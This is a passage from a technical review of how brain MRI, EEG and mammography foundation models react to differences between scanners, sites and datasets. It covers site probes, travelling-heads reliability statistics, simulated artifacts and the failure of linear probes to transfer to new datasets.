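| ABIDE-I, 17 sites | Autism | 52% | 48% | 64% | 52% |

Both models' embeddings identified the site better than connectivity did, but BrainLM's diagnoses were no better than always giving the more common answer. The site was hardest to identify in FBIRN, whose centres had agreed on a common scanning protocol. In ADHD-200, Peking University had scanned three batches on the same type of machine with the same settings, yet one could still be told apart from the other two using BrainLM's embeddings.

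Tao and colleagues conclude that the models amplify site differences, but they did not test untrained copies. Connectivity is a poor substitute for an untrained copy because correlations ignore signal strength, which depends partly on the scanner. BrainLM's embeddings appear to retain signal strength. On ABIDE-I, they predicted the strength of slow fluctuations in each region with an average R² of 0.80, but predicted connectivity with an R² of only 0.02. The gap in site accuracy between the models and connectivity may therefore come from information that connectivity discards, rather than from pretraining.

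Rahbar's fMRI experiment has the opposite limitation, because it included untrained layers but no pretrained model. The site score was 0.81 for the raw connectivity table, 0.65 after one random layer and 0.36 after five, while the R² for age fell from 0.51 to almost zero. The site signal weakened with depth here but strengthened with depth in the structural scans, so each model needs its own controls. It is still unknown whether pretraining adds site information to fMRI models.

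Recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) show the same pattern. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) used a probe to identify which dataset a recording came from, with an AUROC of 1.000 for all five encoders tested. Shuffling the dataset labels lowered this to about 0.5, so the probe was not just memorising noise.

Zare's study also includes a case where a pretrained model beat its untrained control. In detecting seizures, the model REVE had an AUROC of 0.793 with pretrained weights and 0.691 with random ones. But a classifier using ordinary signal measurements reached 0.739, and the interval for pretrained REVE's lead over it included zero.

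### Features that a classifier does not use

A site probe can succeed even if a disease classifier built on the same embedding is unaffected by the site. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. Disease raises both by 1, while moving to another scanner raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Disease doesn't change the difference between the numbers, so a probe can use it to identify the scanner. A classifier can detect disease from their sum, in which the scanner's effects cancel out.

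Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, use coloured shapes to argue the same point, that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a classifier uses some information.

If a change of site shifts the embedding by a vector δ, the log odds from a linear classifier with weights w change by w·δ. The site probe shows that some set of weights responds strongly to δ, but not whether the disease classifier's weights do. Its score is also a poor guide to the size of δ, because it stops rising once the sites are fully separated. A large shift can harm predictions even if the classifier's weight along it is small. For example, if the shift is 10 units long and the weight along it is 0.1, the log odds rise by 1, which turns a probability of 50% into 73%.

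Networks can also store information that didn't help them in training. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, yet a probe recovered the tense of new sentences with about 80% accuracy, much the same as for networks trained on mixed tenses. Some of the tense information came from the word embeddings the networks started with.

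Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured how well the embeddings of six frozen models encode patient characteristics and how much classifiers use them. A probe predicted the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but subtracting the linear trace of sex from the embeddings lowered the AUROC for chest findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUROC of 0.774, but subtracting its trace lowered the AUROC for chest findings by 0.018, the most of any characteristic. The strength of a characteristic's association with the finding in the data best predicted how much the classifiers used it.

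If the same holds for scanning sites, the danger is greatest where site and diagnosis are correlated. Tao and colleagues tested an extreme case, taking healthy children from one ADHD-200 site and patients from another. Their classifiers appeared to diagnose ADHD with 100% accuracy, and did so again when the sites were swapped. When both sites supplied patients and healthy children, accuracy fell to 71% for BrainLM and 61% for SwiFT, below the 73% or so that always answering "healthy" would have achieved.

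A developer can check for milder versions of this problem by running a finished disease classifier on healthy people of similar age and sex from every site. If the average predicted risk differs clearly between sites, the classifier is responding to something other than the disease, even if its overall accuracy is high.

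## How much do the outputs change when the same brain is scanned on another machine?

A comparison of a model's outputs between two hospitals, like a site probe, mixes scanner effects with differences in the people scanned.

Even within one group of volunteers, the effect of a new scanner can be mixed with changes in the people scanned. *Benchmarking the generalizability of brain age models* (Jirsaraie, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2022) tested two brain-age models on children from the Preschool Depression Study, which switched from a Siemens Trio to a Siemens Prisma after three of its five rounds of scanning. The average age was 11.6 years in the Trio scans and 17.4 in the Prisma scans, and the average brightness of the images rose from 160 to 569. If a model's errors change between the two sets, either the new scanner or the children's growth could be the reason. Adjusting statistically for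 age would help little, because the ages in the two sets hardly overlap.

### Keeping the brain the same

A travelling-heads study scans the same volunteers on several scanners. Suppose a model overestimates the age of healthy people by five years more at hospital A than at hospital B. If it estimates that volunteers scanned at both hospitals are two years older at A, the scanners explain two of the five years, and differences between the people scanned at each hospital explain the other three.

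Yamashita and colleagues (2019) combined functional MRI scans of volunteers who travelled between sites with a larger multi-site collection. This let them separate differences caused by the scanners (measurement bias) from differences between the people each site recruited (sampling bias). Both were at least as large as the differences between psychiatric patients and healthy people.

Travelling-heads studies are usually small because each volunteer needs many appointments. In one extreme case, a healthy man of about 50 was scanned on 116 machines over two and a half years, and *CATNUS* describes a test of a segmentation program on 80 of his scans. Scans of one person can show how much scanners differ, but not whether a scanner shifts everyone's results by the same amount.

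The alternative is controlled corruption, in which a program adds a defect such as noise or blur to an existing scan. The brain stays the same, and the researcher knows what changed. But the test covers only the defects the researcher chose to simulate, while a real change of scanner alters many things at once.

### ON-Harmony

*A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* (Warrington, Torchi and colleagues, 2025) presents ON-Harmony, a public collection of scans from 20 healthy volunteers. Each person was scanned on six of eight 3-tesla scanners in Oxford and Nottingham, made by GE, Philips and Siemens. Nine people also had five extra scans on one machine, bringing the total to 165 sessions. The extra scans show how much results vary when only the day and head position change.

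The team extracted hundreds of measurements from each session, including tissue volumes and cortical thickness. Sessions of one person on the same machine were the most alike, and the two Siemens Prisma scanners agreed better with each other than with the other scanners. For several groups of measurements, one person's results varied as much between scanners as different people's results did on a single scanner, and occasionally more. The problem was worse for diffusion and functional MRI than for T1 images, the main input of most structural models.

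These differences are probably smaller than those between ordinary hospitals, which choose their scanner settings independently. Warrington and colleagues matched the UK Biobank protocol as closely as they could on each machine. *Reliability of multi-site UK Biobank MRI brain phenotypes*, a smaller study of eight people at four sites, also used aligned protocols. It found almost no site effect on structural measurements among the Siemens scanners, but the one GE scanner gave noisier images of every volunteer.

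### Agreement and consistency

The usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all variation that comes from real differences between people. For person i on scanner j, a measurement can be written as

$$y_{ij}=\mu+p_i+s_j+e_{ij}$$

where μ is the overall average, p is the person's difference from it, s is an offset that the scanner adds for everyone and e is whatever remains. Each of the last three terms has a variance, and there are two versions of the ICC:

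$$\mathrm{ICC}_{\text{agreement}}=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2},\qquad \mathrm{ICC}_{\text{consistency}}=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Suppose the variance is 9 between people, 3 between scanners and 1 for the remainder. The ICC for absolute agreement is then 9/13, or 0.69, and the ICC for consistency is 9/10, or 0.90. People stay in much the same order from one scanner to another, but their values change.

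Consistency is enough for a hospital that only ranks its own patients on its own scanner. Agreement matters when the hospital uses a threshold set on another machine, or when a patient's second scan comes from a different scanner. *The efficacy of multisite MRI scanners for total brain volume measurements* compared 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla scanners in Saudi Arabia. People ranked in much the same order across the machines, but the volumes of some deep structures and parts of the corpus callosum shifted systematically.

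Both versions of the ICC also depend on who takes part. If the variance between people were 36 instead of 9, agreement would rise from 0.69 to 0.90 on the same scanners. A brain-age model will therefore appear more reliable when tested on people aged 20 to 80 than on a group of 70-year-olds.

Researchers avoid this problem by also reporting the error in the original units. The standard error of measurement between scanners is the square root of the scanner and remaining variances added together, so it is 2 in the example. The smallest detectable change is

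$$\mathrm{SDC}=1.96\times\sqrt{2}\times\mathrm{SEM}$$

The √2 appears because a difference between two measurements contains the error of both. In the example, if the units are years, a change of less than 5.5 years between scans on different machines could be measurement error alone. For two scans on the same machine, the limit would be 2.8 years.

The remainder e combines random noise with any scanner effect that differs between people. Separating the two requires repeated scans of the same person on the same machine, which ON-Harmony's extra sessions provide.

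### How reliable are conventional brain-age programs?

Bos, van Nederpelt and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis*, tested three public brain-age programs on 30 people with multiple sclerosis and 10 healthy volunteers. Each person had two scans on each of three machines (a 3-tesla GE, a 3-tesla Siemens and a 1.5-tesla Siemens), all within four hours. Participants got up and walked a few steps between the two scans on each machine. They calculated the intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) from the gap between predicted and actual age, so the participants' wide age range did not inflate the results.

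| Program | Method | Agreement on one scanner (ICC) | Consistency between scanners (ICC) | Smallest detectable change, one scanner | Smallest detectable change, different scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brainageR | Statistical model of tissue maps | 0.99 | Above 0.93 | 2.1 years | 6.6 years |
| MIDI | 3D convolutional network | Above 0.94 | 0.88 or higher | 3.2 years | 5.6 years |
| DeepBrainNet | 2D convolutional network on slices | Above 0.98 | 0.61 to 0.97 | 2.4 years | 22.7 years |

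All three programs were very reliable on a single machine, but that is a poor predictor of their reliability across machines. *Longitudinal brain-age predictions comprising long-duration spaceflight missions* reports similarly high ICCs, 0.94 to 0.97, for three other models on scans taken half an hour apart. A developer who reports only same-machine tests could easily miss a problem as large as DeepBrainNet's.

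DeepBrainNet predicted systematically lower ages on the GE scanner than on the two Siemens scanners. Subtracting the average difference would not solve this, because the size of the shift must have varied from person to person. The consistency score ignores any fixed offset, yet it was only 0.61 and 0.63 between the GE and Siemens scanners.

Training on data from many sites did not prevent the outputs from changing between scanners. DeepBrainNet's training data covered 11,729 people from 18 datasets, and brainageR's covered 3,377 people from seven. The programs also differ in preprocessing and design, and three programs are too few to identify the cause.

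The average difference between patients and volunteers changed much less between scanners. With DeepBrainNet, the gap between predicted and actual age was 4.5 to 5.2 years larger in people with multiple sclerosis than in volunteers on all three machines. A program can therefore be useful for comparing groups on one scanner but useless for following a patient who moves between hospitals.

### Volumes of brain structures

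Brain segmentation programs are generally more reliable for large structures than for small ones. *Reliability of brain atrophy measurements in multiple sclerosis using MRI* compares six free packages on 21 patients. On one scanner, agreement was above 0.9 for the volumes of the whole brain, grey matter, white matter and fluid, but ranged from 0.64 to 0.99 for smaller deep structures. Consistency between scanners was mostly above 0.7, but fell as low as 0.4 for the accumbens, one of the smallest structures.

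Kondrateva, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tested two neural-network programs, FastSurfer and SynthSeg, in *Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain Tissue Segmentation Across MRI Scanners*. In their earlier preprint, the volumes of small structures such as the amygdala varied by up to 7–8% between repeated scans, even under controlled conditions. They question whether such programs can detect real changes of 5% to 10% in pea-sized structures.

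Differences between scanners limit the use of icobrain, a clinical program that measures brain volumes. According to *A Contrast Augmentation Approach to Improve Multi-Scanner Generalization in MRI*, users can rely on its comparisons over time only if both scans came from the same scanner or a compatible one.

### Foundation models on travelling heads

Navarro-González and colleagues tested how foundation models handle scans of the same people from different scanners in *Cross-Scanner Reliability of Brain MRI Foundation Model Embeddings* (March 2026). Luu and Tuchinov say the study covered the same 20 people on eight scanners, which matches the ON-Harmony dataset. They also say that encoders trained with anatomical measurements or age as labels gave stable embeddings across scanners, while self-supervised encoders, including BrainIAC, did not.

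The training objectives are a plausible explanation. *Anatomical foundation models for brain MRIs* (2024) introduces AnatCL, a label-guided encoder trained with a contrastive method that uses age and anatomical measurements to help decide which scans should have similar embeddings. When two people of the same age and similar anatomy are scanned on different machines, the network can lower its training loss by ignoring the machine. BrainIAC's SimCLR training gives no such incentive, because it matches only altered copies of the same scan.

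Navarro and colleagues also presented results on BrainIAC at the annual meeting of the International Society for Magnetic Resonance in Medicine (ISMRM) in May 2026. According to the session programme, ISMRM's *Foundation Models* (2026), they concluded that foundation models' embeddings retain some site information and that varying brightness or contrast during training may help.

Self-supervision may not generally be the cause, however, since 3DINO also learned without labels and was the most stable model in the largest test with simulated defects.

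### Seven simulated defects

Mielcarz and colleagues took scans of 95 glioma patients from BraTS-Africa, each with four sequences, and applied seven artifacts at five strengths to produce 13,300 altered scans. Four artifacts (noise, blur, uneven brightness and a contrast change that raises every brightness value to a power) change the image directly. The other three (Gibbs ringing, spikes and ghosting) change the scan's spatial frequencies. Spikes are isolated false frequency values that cover the image in stripes, and ghosting adds faint displaced copies of the head.

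The researchers ran the clean and altered scans through five frozen encoders and compared the embeddings with a measure called linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Take the clean embeddings of all the patients, subtract the average and calculate the inner product for every pair of patients a and b. This gives a table K that records which patients resemble each other. The altered scans give a second table L, and CKA measures how well the two tables match:

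$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}L_{ab}}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}L_{ab}^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the artifact left the pattern of resemblances unchanged, and a value near 0 means little of the pattern remained. The table below summarises the results for T1 scans, which were broadly similar to those for the other sequences.

| Encoder | Pretraining | Most stable under | Least stable under |
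|---|---|---|---|
| 3DINO | Many organs, self-distillation | Noise, blur, contrast, ghosting, ringing | Spikes and strong uneven brightness, with a gradual decline |
| NeuroVFM | Clinical brain scans, joint-embedding prediction | Blur, contrast, ghosting, ringing | Spikes |
| Neuro-SimCLR | Brain MRI, contrastive | Ghosting, ringing | Noise, uneven brightness, spikes |
| BrainFM | Brain scans, supervised tasks | Mild versions of most artifacts | Noise, blur, uneven brightness, ghosting, ringing |
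| BrainIAC | Brain MRI, contrastive | None clearly | Most artifacts, with CKA near zero for spikes, ghosting and ringing |

BrainIAC and Neuro-SimCLR were both trained on brain MRI with the SimCLR objective, but ghosting and ringing affected them very differently. The training objective and the organ therefore do not determine an encoder's stability on their own. The architecture may explain some of the difference, since BrainIAC is a vision transformer and Neuro-SimCLR is a convolutional network, but their pretraining data and preprocessing also differ.

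Training a model on an artifact does not guarantee that it will be stable under that artifact. 3DINO was trained with random contrast changes and simulated ringing, and it handled both well. BrainIAC's embeddings changed a lot under blur and noise, even though its preprint lists both among the alterations used in training. The published version may have been trained with different alterations.

Mielcarz and colleagues also used a measure called RankMe to estimate how many directions the embeddings spread over. RankMe hardly changed in many cases where CKA fell sharply. In those cases, the artifacts rearranged the patients in the embedding space without squeezing them into fewer directions, so a tester who checked only RankMe would have missed the damage.

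Part of 3DINO's lead over BrainIAC may come from CKA's bias on small samples. If two sets of embeddings are unrelated but each spreads evenly over r directions, their CKA on n scans still averages about r/(r + n). With 95 scans, this is 0.05 for five directions and 0.39 for 60. 3DINO had the highest RankMe of the five models and BrainIAC one of the lower ones, so the bias probably raises 3DINO's CKA more. The bias cannot explain the whole ranking, because Neuro-SimCLR also had a low RankMe and still did well under ghosting and ringing.

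The artifact strengths also have no fixed relation to real scanners. Mielcarz and colleagues chose them by eye, from subtle to severe, while keeping the anatomy recognisable. The results show which encoders are more fragile, but not how much an embedding would change between, say, a GE and a Siemens scanner.

They then ran TumorSynth, a separate program that outlines brain tissue and tumours, on the same altered scans. Ghosting changed its outlines the most. The Dice overlap between the outlines of the clean and altered scans fell from 0.79 at the mildest setting to 0.69 at the strongest. Ghosting hardly affected the embeddings of 3DINO, NeuroVFM and Neuro-SimCLR. Because an artifact that barely affects one network can harm another's results, a hospital would need to test the model it plans to use.

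### Stable but wrong

A model can easily be stable across scanners without being accurate. A brain-age model that adds ten years to everyone's age on every scanner would give perfect agreement between scanners, and so would a model that has learned to measure skull size. In *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (2026), simple measures of image similarity, with no foundation model, matched scans of the same person from a GE and a Siemens machine with an AUROC above 0.986. The test had only nine people, but it suggests that an embedding can be recognisably the same person's on two scanners without containing anything useful about disease.

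Bos and colleagues' test of three brain-age programs also shows that a more reproducible program can be less sensitive to disease. MIDI had the smallest detectable change between scanners, but it was the only one whose results did not clearly differ between people with multiple sclerosis and healthy volunteers. The two groups differed clearly on every scanner with DeepBrainNet, which was by far the least reproducible. The study had only ten healthy volunteers, so the lack of a clear difference with MIDI could be due to chance.

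CKA also misses a constant shift in the embeddings, because it subtracts the average embedding from each set of scans. If a new scanner moved every embedding by the same amount in the same direction, CKA would still be exactly 1, but a classifier trained on the old scanner could give every patient a different probability. This may have happened with NeuroVFM, whose embeddings had a high CKA under several artifacts even though the altered scans formed separate groups for different artifacts in a two-dimensional plot. The ICC for consistency also ignores a fixed offset.

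Poor reliability does limit accuracy. If measurement errors are unrelated to the true value, the correlation between a measurement and the true value cannot exceed the square root of the measurement's reliability. In the earlier example, the limit is 0.83 when patients from all the scanners are pooled and 0.95 when all patients are scanned on the same machine.

This limit applies to a model's final output, such as a predicted age or the probability of a mutation, rather than to its embedding. Embeddings can change a lot in directions that a classifier ignores, so BrainIAC's instability does not prove that every classifier built on it would fail on a new scanner. Researchers could test a finished classifier by running it on travelling-heads scans and calculating the ICC for agreement of its probabilities. ON-Harmony would be only a partial test, because its volunteers are healthy and aged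 18 to 55, and changing scanners may affect the appearance of a tumour or a stroke differently from that of healthy tissue.

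## Why does a classifier trained on these features fail on a new dataset?

A travelling-heads study scans the same people on different scanners. When a hospital adopts a model developed elsewhere, the patients, scanner settings and file preparation all change at once. Luu and Tuchinov tested this harder case by training linear probes on frozen features from 16 public datasets and testing them on a seventeenth. They then tried to find out why the probes failed.

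### Recognising the sequence in 17 datasets

The datasets contain scans of healthy people and of adults with brain tumours, multiple sclerosis, stroke, epilepsy, dementia or Parkinson's disease. Luu and Tuchinov took at most about 300 scans from each dataset, 4,167 in all, so that none would dominate. They resampled every scan to 2-millimetre voxels in a box large enough for the whole head, then applied, for each encoder, the brightness scaling used in that encoder's pretraining.

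The probe was trained to recognise the MRI sequence (T1, T1 with contrast agent, T2 or FLAIR) because sequence is the only label that all 17 datasets share. Each dataset mostly covers one disease, so a probe trained to recognise a disease could hardly be tested on the others. Hospitals don't need a foundation model to identify the sequence, since the scanner normally records it in the file, but an easy label helps explain why a probe fails. If an encoder clearly separates T1 from T2 within every dataset, a failure on a new dataset cannot come from information missing from the features.

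The table shows balanced accuracy for the ten datasets with more than one sequence. The probe learned from other patients in the same dataset for the "within" column, and from the other 16 datasets for the "new dataset" column. Guessing among four sequences would score 0.25.

| Features | Within a dataset | On a new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 26 hand-designed image statistics | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Untrained convolutional network | 0.93 | 0.49 |
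| MedicalNet | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| SwinUNETR, pretrained on CT | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| BrainIAC | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| BrainFM | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 3DINO | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The two brain-specific models, BrainIAC and BrainFM, were right about half the time on a new dataset, roughly as often as a network with random weights. 3DINO and SAM-Med3D did much better, but their scores still fell by about 0.25, too much for a reliable sequence classifier.

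On the other seven datasets, which have one sequence each, 3DINO was right for 97% of scans and SAM-Med3D for 85%. Six of these datasets contain only T1 scans, so a program that always answered "T1" would average 86%.

### Three possible causes

Luu and Tuchinov considered three explanations and devised a test for each.

| Possible cause | Test | Expected result if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
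| The features identify the source dataset, and this gets in the way | Compare how well a probe can name the dataset with how well the sequence probe transfers | Encoders that reveal the dataset most clearly transfer worst |
| Each dataset shifts all its embeddings by a constant amount | Subtract each dataset's average embedding before training and testing | Accuracy on new datasets recovers |
| The difference between sequences points in a different direction in each dataset | Measure how well the directions agree | The probe works only on datasets whose directions match those in training |

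For the last test they defined a direction-consistency score. Let μ with the subscripts d and m be the average embedding of sequence m in dataset d, and let c be the plain average of these over the dataset's sequences. The offset

$$o_{d,m}=\mu_{d,m}-c_d$$

describes how one sequence differs from the rest of its own dataset, wherever that dataset lies in the embedding space. Averaging a sequence's offsets over the multi-sequence training datasets that contain it gives the typical training offset, written t with the sequence's number as its subscript. For a new dataset h with K sequences, the score is

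$$C(h)=\frac{\cos(o_{h,1},t_1)+\cdots+\cos(o_{h,K},t_K)}{K}$$

The cosine is 1 if the new dataset's offset points the same way as the average training offset, 0 if the two are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the home dataset's T1 scans lie around (1, 0) and its T2 scans around (−1, 0). A classifier trained on this dataset learns to predict T1 when the first number is positive. The table adds two new datasets.

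| Dataset | T1 average | T2 average | T1 after subtracting the dataset's mean | T2 after subtracting the dataset's mean | Consistency with home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | |
| Shifted | (−2, 5) | (−4, 5) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Turned | (−3, 6) | (−3, 4) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0 |

In both new datasets the first number is always negative, so the classifier labels every scan T2. Subtracting the mean completely fixes this for the shifted dataset. It doesn't help with the turned dataset, because the first number becomes 0 for both sequences and the classifier can't tell them apart. A new classifier trained on the turned dataset could still separate the sequences perfectly using the second number.

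Training on pooled data hides the problem. After centring, a classifier that adds the two numbers works on both the home dataset and the turned one. It fails on a further dataset with T1 around (0.7, −0.7) and T2 around (−0.7, 0.7), because both sums are 0. Luu and Tuchinov reduced each embedding to at most 100 numbers, which is still enough for a probe to fit each training dataset in its own way. Their probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.72 to 0.95 when every dataset contributed training scans.

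The directions can also agree partly. If a dataset's T1 offset is turned by 60 degrees instead of 90, the consistency is 0.5 and the centred T1 scans lie on average 0.5 from the classifier's boundary instead of 1. If individual scans vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the classifier is right for 84% of them, down from 98% on the dataset it was trained on. Even if the directions match exactly, the classifier is right for only 69% of scans when the standard deviation is 2.

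The result of the centring test depends on the mix of sequences. If 90% of the home scans were T1, their overall mean would be (0.8, 0), and subtracting it would move T1 scans to 0.2, almost on the boundary. Luu and Tuchinov therefore ran a second version that subtracts the class-balanced centre c. A hospital couldn't use this version because it needs the new dataset's labels, but it shows the best that any correction for a constant shift could achieve.

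### What the tests showed

Encoders whose features identified the source dataset more accurately did not transfer worse. 3DINO's features identified it best and also transferred best, while the same network with random weights identified it worst and reached only 0.50 on new datasets. This is good evidence that a strong dataset signal doesn't prevent transfer. It is weaker evidence that the signal is harmless, because nearly all the encoders identified the dataset so accurately that their scores on that task could hardly differ.

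With most encoders, a scan's ten nearest neighbours came from the same dataset more often than they had the same sequence. For BrainFM, 88% came from the same dataset and 77% had the same sequence. Only 3DINO showed the reverse, by a small margin, with 87% from the same dataset and 89% with the same sequence.

Neither version of centring significantly changed any encoder's accuracy on new datasets, and most encoders did slightly worse. 3DINO's accuracy rose by 0.06, which could be chance. The two versions' results differed by at most 0.01, so an uneven mix of sequences was not the problem.

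The probe was more accurate where the direction consistency score was higher, with a Spearman correlation of 0.60 across 11 sets of features (the eight in the table and three controls) and ten test datasets. The correlation was positive within ten of the 11 sets, so the score can distinguish the datasets on which an encoder fails from those on which it works. Luu and Tuchinov note that some of this correlation is built in, because the score uses the new dataset's labels. A version calculated from the training datasets alone was still associated with accuracy on new datasets across the 11 sets of features, with a correlation of 0.69.

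The directions probably differ partly for physical reasons. Hospitals run different pulse sequences under the same name, and preprocessing changes which tissues remain in the image. In a scan of the whole head, the fluid in the eyes is bright on T2 and dark on T1, so a network can use the eyes to tell the sequences apart. Skull-stripped scans don't include the eyes, so their T1 and T2 images differ only in the brain.

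Consistency explains differences between datasets better than differences between models. BrainIAC scored 0.46, close to 3DINO (0.45) and SAM-Med3D (0.48), but did far worse on new datasets. Its offsets pointed the same way across datasets but were small compared with the scatter of individual scans, as in the example with a scatter of 2. Disagreement between offsets is a better explanation for BrainFM, which scored 0.30. The four baselines scored lowest (0.11 to 0.21).

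Luu and Tuchinov write that 3DINO acquired its consistency during pretraining, but its network already scored 0.44 for consistency with random weights. Pretraining instead raised the accuracy within a dataset, from 0.86 to 0.97. It therefore seems to have separated the sequences more widely along directions that already agreed fairly well.

### Why brain-specific pretraining did not help

3DINO and SAM-Med3D beat the untrained convolutional network on all ten test datasets, by an average of 0.23 and 0.20 respectively. Both p-values were 0.002, the smallest a paired signed-rank test can give with ten datasets. BrainIAC's lead was 0.01 and BrainFM's was 0.06, and either could be due to chance.

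Luu and Tuchinov suggest that breadth of pretraining matters most. 3DINO learned from 35 studies covering more than ten parts of the body, according to Mielcarz and colleagues, and SAM-Med3D learned from CT and MRI scans of many organs. A network trained on scans from many machines and protocols may learn to represent contrast the same way across them, whereas one trained on a narrower collection can represent each source separately. The amount of data is an unlikely explanation, since SAM-Med3D's 22,000 images are fewer than BrainIAC's 32,015 scans. The training method is also unlikely to be the explanation, because 3DINO and SAM-Med3D were trained in different ways.

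Two models on each side are weak evidence for this conclusion. The choice of label may also have put BrainFM at a disadvantage, because its random-contrast training was meant to make it ignore contrast, and a network that ignored contrast completely could not recognise the sequence at all. The result is more informative about BrainIAC, whose training included no such step. It also matches the test on simulated artifacts, which ranked 3DINO, BrainFM and BrainIAC in the same order.

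Four controls address simpler explanations:

- **Architecture.** 3DINO's transformer scored 0.50 with random weights and 0.72 after pretraining, so its design alone does not explain its lead.
- **Skull stripping.** BrainIAC and BrainFM learned from scans without skulls, but ten of the 17 datasets include them. On the five test datasets without skulls, BrainIAC reached 0.55 and BrainFM 0.64, still well behind SAM-Med3D (0.75) and 3DINO (0.81).
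- **Overlap.** The pretraining data of 3DINO or SAM-Med3D may have included UPENN-GBM. Without that dataset, their leads over the untrained network were 0.25 and 0.20. Developers do not fully document their pretraining data, though, so other overlaps are possible.
- **Brightness scaling.** This control made a real difference. 3DINO normally receives images whose brightness runs from −1 to 1, with the most extreme values cut off. When Luu and Tuchinov instead gave it z-scores, which most of the other networks received, its accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.62. When they gave MedicalNet 3DINO's scaling, its accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.60.

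A z-score subtracts the average brightness of all non-zero voxels and divides by their standard deviation. Once the skull has been removed from a scan, the background is exactly zero and is excluded. In other scans, the air around the head contains faint noise, so those voxels are included and the same brain tissue ends up with a different value. This may be why the scaling mattered so much.

Changing the scaling raised MedicalNet above both brain-specific models, a larger effect than any benefit of brain-specific pretraining in the study. Luu and Tuchinov did not try the new scaling on BrainIAC or the untrained convolutional network. When 3DINO and the untrained network both used z-scores, 3DINO's lead was 0.14 rather than 0.23. Pretraining still helped, but a good part of the gap in the headline results comes from a preprocessing step that any user could change.

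### Sex behaves differently

Luu and Tuchinov repeated the test with the person's sex as the label. Ten datasets record sex, for a total of 2,186 scans, and random guessing would score 0.50. To keep the mix of sequences from affecting the calculation, they computed the difference between men and women within each sequence and then averaged the differences.

| Features | Direction consistency | On a new dataset | After subtracting each dataset's mean |
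|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed statistics | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Untrained convolutional network | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| MedicalNet | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| SwinUNETR, pretrained on CT | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| BrainIAC | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| BrainFM | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 3DINO | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

All the scores are low, and broad pretraining gave almost no advantage. 3DINO did about as well as the untrained network, which had the most consistent direction. Men have larger heads on average, and the preprocessing did not scale heads to a common size, so a crude summary of the image may already contain most of the information these probes used.

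Centring clearly helped only the hand-designed statistics, raising their score from 0.51 to 0.61, a statistically significant gain. These statistics include raw brightness values, so a constant offset between datasets is to be expected. The gains for MedicalNet and BrainFM could be due to chance.

Direction consistency again correlated with success on new datasets, but more weakly (0.42). The sex results are also harder to interpret than the sequence results, because Luu and Tuchinov do not report how well the probes recognise sex within each dataset. The features may contain little information about sex that a linear probe can use, in which case neither a shift nor a disagreement of directions is the main problem.

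This limits how far the study overturns Rahbar's finding that pretraining gave no reliable advantage. In both studies, Luu and Tuchinov's CT-pretrained SwinUNETR, the only pretrained design Rahbar tested, did no better than an untrained network. 3DINO did better, so the finding doesn't extend to every model, at least for recognising contrast. For predicting sex, the one target both studies tested, 3DINO's lead over the untrained convolutional network was 0.01.

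There are also only ten test datasets. Six contain scans of tumour patients, three of people with multiple sclerosis and one of healthy people. Three of the tumour datasets come from the BraTS collections and share a processing grid, so whenever one of them was the test set, two similar ones remained in the training data. The correlation of 0.60 is based on 110 pairs, but each dataset appears in 11 of them, so the correlation is less certain than one based on 110 independent results.

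### The same failure in mammography

Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, ran a similar test on breast X-rays with clinical labels. They froze 15 encoders, trained a linear probe on one dataset for each of three tasks and tested it on up to 12 others. The tasks were grading breast density, predicting the radiologist's BI-RADS category (a rating of how suspicious the X-ray looks for cancer) and detecting cancer. For density and BI-RADS, the average AUROC was 0.092 lower on the new datasets than on the training dataset.

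For cancer, the score was 0.017 higher, which is probably an artifact of the labels. Some datasets derive "cancer" from the radiologist's category, while others use separate annotations. Some also contain far more cancers than a screening clinic would see. A dataset with easier cases can raise the score even if the features transfer badly.

The table gives the average AUROC on new datasets for four of the encoders. DINOv3 learned only from natural images, and Nguyen and colleagues made a second version by training it further on EMBED, a large American mammography collection. MaMA and Mammo-FM are vision-language models trained on mammograms paired with text.

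| Encoder | BI-RADS | Density | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.635 | 0.848 | 0.677 |
| DINOv3, further trained on EMBED | 0.601 | 0.853 | 0.626 |
| MaMA | 0.646 | 0.865 | 0.718 |
| Mammo-FM | 0.688 | 0.846 | 0.714 |

Extra training on mammograms lowered the scores for two tasks and barely raised the score for the third, density, whose probe was also trained on EMBED. This matches the brain MRI result, in which pretraining on the right organ was not enough. But the best two models were also specific to mammography, so specialised pretraining is not itself a handicap. Their advantage seems to come from their training text. MaMA's text came from records that included breast density, and it led on density. Mammo-FM learned from radiologists' reports and led on BI-RADS.

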